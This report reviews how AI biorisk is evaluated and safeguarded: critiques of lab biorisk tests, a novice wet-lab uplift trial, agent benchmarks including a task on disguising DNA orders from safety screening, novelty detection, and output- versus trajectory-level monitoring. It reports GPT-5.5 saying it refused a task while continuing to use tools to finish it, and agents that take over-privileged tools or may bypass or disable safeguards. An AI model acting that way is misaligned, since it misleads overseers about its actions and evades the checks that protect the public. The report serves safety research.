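Readers outside a company can look for these faults only if the company publishes enough detail. Ho and Berg (2025), researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, reviewed what eight developers had published about biological risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, they conclude that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

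Ho and Berg note that models had quickly saturated most of the public tests, and they question what some of these tests measure. In ProtocolQA, for instance, a model has to find errors that the test's designers put into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could just read the correct protocol. Ho and Berg also criticize private tests because outsiders know too little about them. They observe that in Anthropic's trial of weapons planning, reaching the upper threshold of 5 times the internet-only average would take a score of 125%, and Anthropic hadn't said whether scores could exceed 100%.

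Ho and Berg's last objection is that the tests hardly cover the physical obstacles, namely hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the available evidence couldn't rule the danger out.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* addresses the lack of detail with a checklist that asks developers to state, among other things, the threat model, the score that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, the safeguards active during testing, the prompting methods and how well human experts did. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by fully describing a poor test.

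Reed and colleagues, who helped write the standard, applied it to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate it. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met in part or in full by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing the prompting methods fully and stating what result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. The last of these is close to what Peinador Veiga wants evaluators to make explicit. Some omissions would have been easy to fix. For example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from published papers, they found that the model beat experts on three of six tests.

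### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Better reports still wouldn't show whether models with high scores help people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in four-hour sessions, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

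In the core sequence, participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble DNA and produce a type of virus used in gene therapy. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered completion greatly or helped it substantially. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

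Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that language models increased success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

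The trial also tested together the assumptions behind a score such as o3's 44% on VCT, and they seem to have held up poorly. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and people with models requested the correct materials about as often as people without them. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching.

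Novices gain far more from language models when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so some of their ability was lost even without any physical work. The two studies used different tasks, so 4.16 and 1.4 are not directly comparable, but the contrast supports Ho and Berg's complaint that developers' tests leave out physical obstacles.

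The trial doesn't test the worst case either. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the work, which an attacker couldn't count on. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more practice with language models and better software for using them. The newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025, and developers have released more capable ones since.

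The best argument for keeping benchmarks is that such trials are slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, too late to inform a decision about any of the models involved. A developer can run a benchmark before each release. Ho and Berg note that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, although a high score is ambiguous, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* argues that published results give governments and companies time to prepare safeguards. On this view, a high score is a reason to begin slower and more expensive tests, and perhaps to add precautions in the meantime.

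A benchmark can give early warning only while some models still fail it, so VCT remains useful and WMDP-Bio mostly doesn't. o3 outscored virologists on VCT before anyone had shown that such models help novices in the lab. That is acceptable for an early warning, but nobody yet knows how early it was.

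## Testing and safeguarding AI systems that do new science

The Virology Capabilities Test works as an early warning because virologists already know the answers to its questions. Lila Sciences wants its AI systems to make new discoveries by running experiments in automated laboratories. Evaluators of such a system have no answer key, and its mistakes can lead to dangerous experiments as well as wrong answers.

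### Lila's models and laboratories

Peinador Veiga says Lila develops AI models for scientific reasoning and is building a laboratory automation platform "with broad experimental coverage, not just narrow workflows". According to Lila Sciences' web page *LILA’s ADVANCED AI*, the model proposes an experiment, robotic instruments in an "AI Science Factory" carry it out, and the model learns from the result. Software can check a program or a mathematical proof and reward a model for getting it right. Most science is hard to verify that way, so Lila uses real experiments instead.

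It is less clear how much of this works without people. In an April blog post, *Scientific Superintelligence* (2026), Lila Sciences counts itself among those building systems that run physical laboratories autonomously. A few months earlier, Nangia (2025) reported in *Lila Sciences*, a profile for investors, that scientists still had to supervise the machinery and that the company had one AI Science Factory in development.

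Nangia also repeats a claim by Lila's chief executive that three people with no expertise in mRNA biology used the platform for four months and found mRNA sequences more than three times as efficient as those in leading COVID-19 vaccines. Lila hadn't released the data by December 2025. If the claim is true, the platform gave non-specialists a large uplift, and an evaluator would want to know whether it could help them as much with something harmful.

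Peinador Veiga names three safety problems that come from connecting AI models to laboratories. Evaluators have to judge results beyond known science, where ground truth is "unavailable by definition". They have to understand how agents interact with laboratory equipment and build safeguards against the risks this introduces. They also have to widen their threat models.

### Misuse and unsafe autonomous execution

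Peinador Veiga wants new tests to cover both misuse and "unsafe autonomous execution", a term he doesn't define. It presumably means that an agent does something dangerous while carrying out a harmless request. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of an AI scientist that optimises for efficiency and might skip safety tests outside the body and go straight to animal experiments.

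An evaluator tests for misuse by making a harmful request and measuring how much the system helps. To test for unsafe execution, the evaluator could give an agent a legitimate goal, leave a dangerous shortcut available and see whether the agent takes it. Refusal training does little to stop the agent from taking the shortcut, because nobody has made a harmful request.

A check on execution can also miss misuse, because an experiment can run without error and still produce something dangerous. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. AutoDNA simulates the code for its instruments before running it, which might catch an attempt to measure a sample that isn't in the machine yet. But Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that screening for misuse requires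 a separate assessment of the proposed work.

According to *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), existing tests of AI for science concentrate on access to high-risk knowledge and the robustness of safeguards, with less attention to hazards that arise within an automated workflow. Evaluators could measure, for example, which tools an agent chooses. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, reports that agents routinely choose tools with more privileges than the job needs. In a laboratory, an agent that only needs to read a freezer's temperature might use an account that can also change it.

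Older threat models don't fit such agents well. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe an early division of the risks into two groups. Language models "raise the floor" by making dual-use knowledge accessible to novices, while specialised biological models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, "raise the ceiling" on what experts can do. An agent that operates biological models for its user could do both.

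The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, adds a third concern, loss of control. Agents may run parts of a biological workflow with so little human involvement that harmful activity becomes harder to detect or stop. The brief also warns that an agent and a biological tool may together create risks that testing each separately would miss.

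Peinador Veiga wants threat models to cover "all possible catastrophic risk vectors", which nobody can literally do. Lila Sciences has advertised a job with a more workable aim, which is to assess how Lila's capabilities interact with general-purpose models and narrow scientific tools. An attacker might plan everything with another company's model and need Lila's laboratory for just one step, which could look innocent on its own.

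### What agents have done on computers and in laboratories

Most of the 2026 evidence on AI agents in biology comes from tasks done entirely on a computer. In ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues set three tasks that correspond to steps on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence. Software grades the finished work against fixed criteria and gives partial credit. Each of eight models attempted every task ten times. The human experts had a doctorate in biology or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They worked without AI and had up to five hours per task.

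| ABC-Bench task | Human experts, average score | Models, lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments that assemble into a longer sequence | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Disguising DNA orders from safety screening | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

The model scores exclude refusals, and only four of the eight models answered often enough on the disguising task to get a score. Every model with a score beat the median expert. Liu and colleagues caution that an agent can largely complete all three tasks by writing code, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about parts of the work that don't involve programming.

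They also tested the robot task in a physical laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high and a standard DNA assembly kit. A human assistant gave the model the manufacturer's instructions, webcam photographs of the robot's deck, and the positions and concentrations of the materials. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. When the program failed to compile, the assistant passed the error message back to the model and changed nothing else. Sequencing confirmed that the DNA assembled correctly in all three experiments.

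The model did better here than in simulation, probably because the assistant kept returning errors until the program ran, whereas in simulation the model didn't always check its own work. The model succeeded three times out of three, which shows that it can do the job, but its true success rate could be as low as about 30%.

SecureBio, whose researchers led development of ABC-Bench, used the benchmark in April 2026 to assess a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but set no records. SecureBio also ran ABLE, a set of nine computer-only tasks that follow a dual-use protein design project from planning to checking the finished design. The agent must use specialised biological models such as AlphaFold 3. GPT-5.5 did about as well as other leading models when it answered, but it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from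 the scores. Human experts provided a comparison on only three of the nine tasks.

Larger physical demonstrations have involved harmless tasks. According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a target protein by 40%. The AutoDNA demonstrations involved DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. Turner notes that people built and configured AutoDNA, prepared and restocked its supplies, handled some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

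Automation could still make hands-on skill less of a barrier, because a robot can do some of the manual work that the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had to do themselves. None of these demonstrations shows that a novice with such a robot could complete a dangerous project.

### Recognising and judging a new result

Peinador Veiga asks how an evaluator could detect that a model is entering "novel territory" instead of recalling or recombining its training data. Suppose a model proposes a catalyst. That exact catalyst may be in its training data, or the model may have combined a metal from one paper with a support material from another. It may also have found something that doesn't follow from either paper. An evaluator can search papers and patents for close matches. A match suggests recall, but failing to find one proves little, because the evaluator may not have access to the training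 data and a search can miss a result described in different words.

The line between recombination and novelty is also vague, since much human science recombines known parts. Where the line falls may not matter for safety, because combining two familiar methods could create a hazard that nobody has described.

One way to make progress is to set a task that has no published method but has an answer that software can check. The disguising task in ABC-Bench comes close, since it has no published protocol. Liu and colleagues found that models did worst on this task and concluded that models are weaker at conceptual leaps than at established methods. The evidence is weak, because only four models had scores and one scored 0.57 on both this task and the robot task. The task may also be hard for reasons unrelated to novelty.

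Evaluators can also take answers from unpublished research. In one conversation, SecureBio's experts gave GPT-5.5 a research aim and a set of samples, and it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real follow-up study. The study hadn't been published, so the model presumably couldn't have recalled them from a paper. But this was a single case, and a good specialist might have proposed the same experiments, so it is better evidence of strong planning than of novelty.

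Peinador Veiga also asks how to evaluate the quality and plausibility of new output. Experts can rate a proposal, but they may reject a correct result because it is surprising or accept a wrong one because it sounds familiar. Lila addresses this by running the experiment, which works well for a catalyst because a laboratory can measure its activity. Testing a suspected poison would require the laboratory to make it, so evaluators would have to rely largely on predictions and expert judgement for the most dangerous candidates.

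### Novelty as a trigger for extra checks

Peinador Veiga suggests that detected novelty might trigger additional safety checks during deployment. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 experiments, of which 100 are hazardous. A detector that flags 90% of the hazardous experiments and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 90 hazardous experiments and 990 that are not hazardous.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
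|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct, because harmless experiments are so much more common. If a human reviewer spent half an hour on each flag, the review would take 540 hours, and 10 hazardous experiments would still pass. A detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless experiments would raise 99 false alarms, so nearly half of its flags would be correct, but it would still miss the same 10 hazardous experiments.

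Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag starts another automatic check, 990 false alarms may be a minor problem, but if it stops the experiment until a person approves it, a tenth of the harmless research has to wait. At a 10% false-alarm rate, a run the size of GPT-5's 36,000 experiments would produce 3,600 flags even if every experiment were harmless. A laboratory could reduce the number of separate reviews by reviewing similar experiments together.

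A real novelty detector would probably do worse than this one, because novelty and hazard differ. A laboratory searching for new materials would trigger it constantly, while a well-known method for making a dangerous pathogen might not trigger it at all. Novelty detection is therefore more promising as an addition to filters for known hazards than as a replacement for them. It would also make sense to use it selectively, for instance on changes to viruses but not on new battery coatings.

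### Monitoring the output or the whole run

Filters built on known dangerous agents have the opposite weakness. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes how researchers inverted a drug-design model so that it generated lethal compounds. A list of known poisons could catch any of these compounds that were on it, and perhaps close relatives, but not unfamiliar ones.

Peinador Veiga asks how to safeguard research to find new compounds that are expected to be benign, and he leaves the question open. A filter could screen compounds by predicted properties, such as toxicity, instead of by name. The predictions would be least reliable for compounds unlike any in the data used to make them.

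He also says that very few open-source classifiers or monitors target dual-use science. That matters for outside researchers, who can't examine the internals of a company's private classifier or run it on their own agents. His proposed projects include building a classifier for a single dual-use capability in biology or chemistry and then trying to defeat it, and comparing two kinds of monitoring on open-source agents.

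Output-level monitoring checks only the final answer, while trajectory-level monitoring follows the whole run, including the model's intermediate reasoning and its tool calls (the instructions it sends to software or instruments). Peinador Veiga considers the difference increasingly important because an autonomous agent can do something dangerous before it gives a final answer. For example, if an agent orders a hazardous material early in a run and ends with a harmless summary, checking the summary is too late to prevent the order.

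In ABLE, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it was refusing a task but kept using its tools, occasionally until it had finished the task. A monitor that only looked for a refusal would have counted those runs as safe. In other cases, the model declined to recommend a tool for a harmful purpose but named correct ones as general examples. An output-level monitor could have caught that if it checked the whole answer. These were computer-only tests of a pre-release model with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off, so they don't show how often these behaviors would occur in the finished product.

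*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026), a chemistry study done entirely on computers, likewise found that a model may stop refusing requests it would otherwise refuse once developers build it into a scientific agent. Evaluators therefore need to test the whole agent.

Watching the whole run creates problems for legitimate research. A monitor has more text to read, sees more of a customer's confidential work, and can raise more false alarms. Suppose a harmless run has 50 steps and a monitor checks each one separately, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per check. If the errors are independent, about 40% of harmless runs will trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A single check of the final answer with the same error rate would flag 1% of them. A monitor that judges the run as a whole could avoid many of these false alarms, but it would have to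 interpret a long and messy record.

Ambiguous research makes the problem worse. *SciTrace* (2026), which proposes safety reasoning over an agent's whole trajectory, includes a case study in which an agent modelled the structure of a resistance protein from a high-priority pathogen. GPT-4o, acting as a safety judge, gave the work 3 out of 5, where 1 is the highest risk. Someone developing a treatment might need that structure, so a monitor that blocked everything with a score of 3 would stop useful medical research along with some dangerous work.

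The Frontier Model Forum also wants agents to be monitored differently from chatbots, because warning signs may be spread across tool calls, code and data access. It doubts that safeguards inside individual biological tools will be enough, since an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. For higher-risk work, it suggests restricted access, extra authorisation, logging and human review. It also suggests giving trusted users access first for safe and defensive work, which could spare some legitimate scientists delays.

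The brief calls its findings preliminary and relies on expert input and other groups' research. It shows that developers share several of Peinador Veiga's concerns, but it doesn't test whether the proposed safeguards work.

### Lila's own safety work

As of September 2026, Lila Sciences doesn't appear to have published a safety framework, a system card or results from its own evaluations. In *join our mission*, the company says only that it is building a team to "responsibly and ethically steward" its work.

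The job advertisements are more specific about what the safety team intends to build. Lila Sciences' *Scientist/Sr. Scientist, AI Safety* lists tests for known and "especially novel" risks from scientific models connected to automated laboratories, and early versions of machine-learning models that would detect and block unsafe behaviour from the AI models and from "physical lab outputs". Checking the laboratory's outputs could catch a hazard that nobody had predicted from the plan, but only after the system had produced it.

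Lila Sciences is advertising for a *Staff / Principal Engineer, Technical Mitigations Research* to begin building its safeguards and then gradually hire a team. The planned systems include refusal classifiers, automated attempts to break the safeguards, and monitoring, and they will cover work on computers and in laboratories. Lila says in the advertisement that it will need safeguards "beyond the current state-of-the-art" because its workflows are new. It hasn't said publicly which of these safeguards already run in its laboratories.
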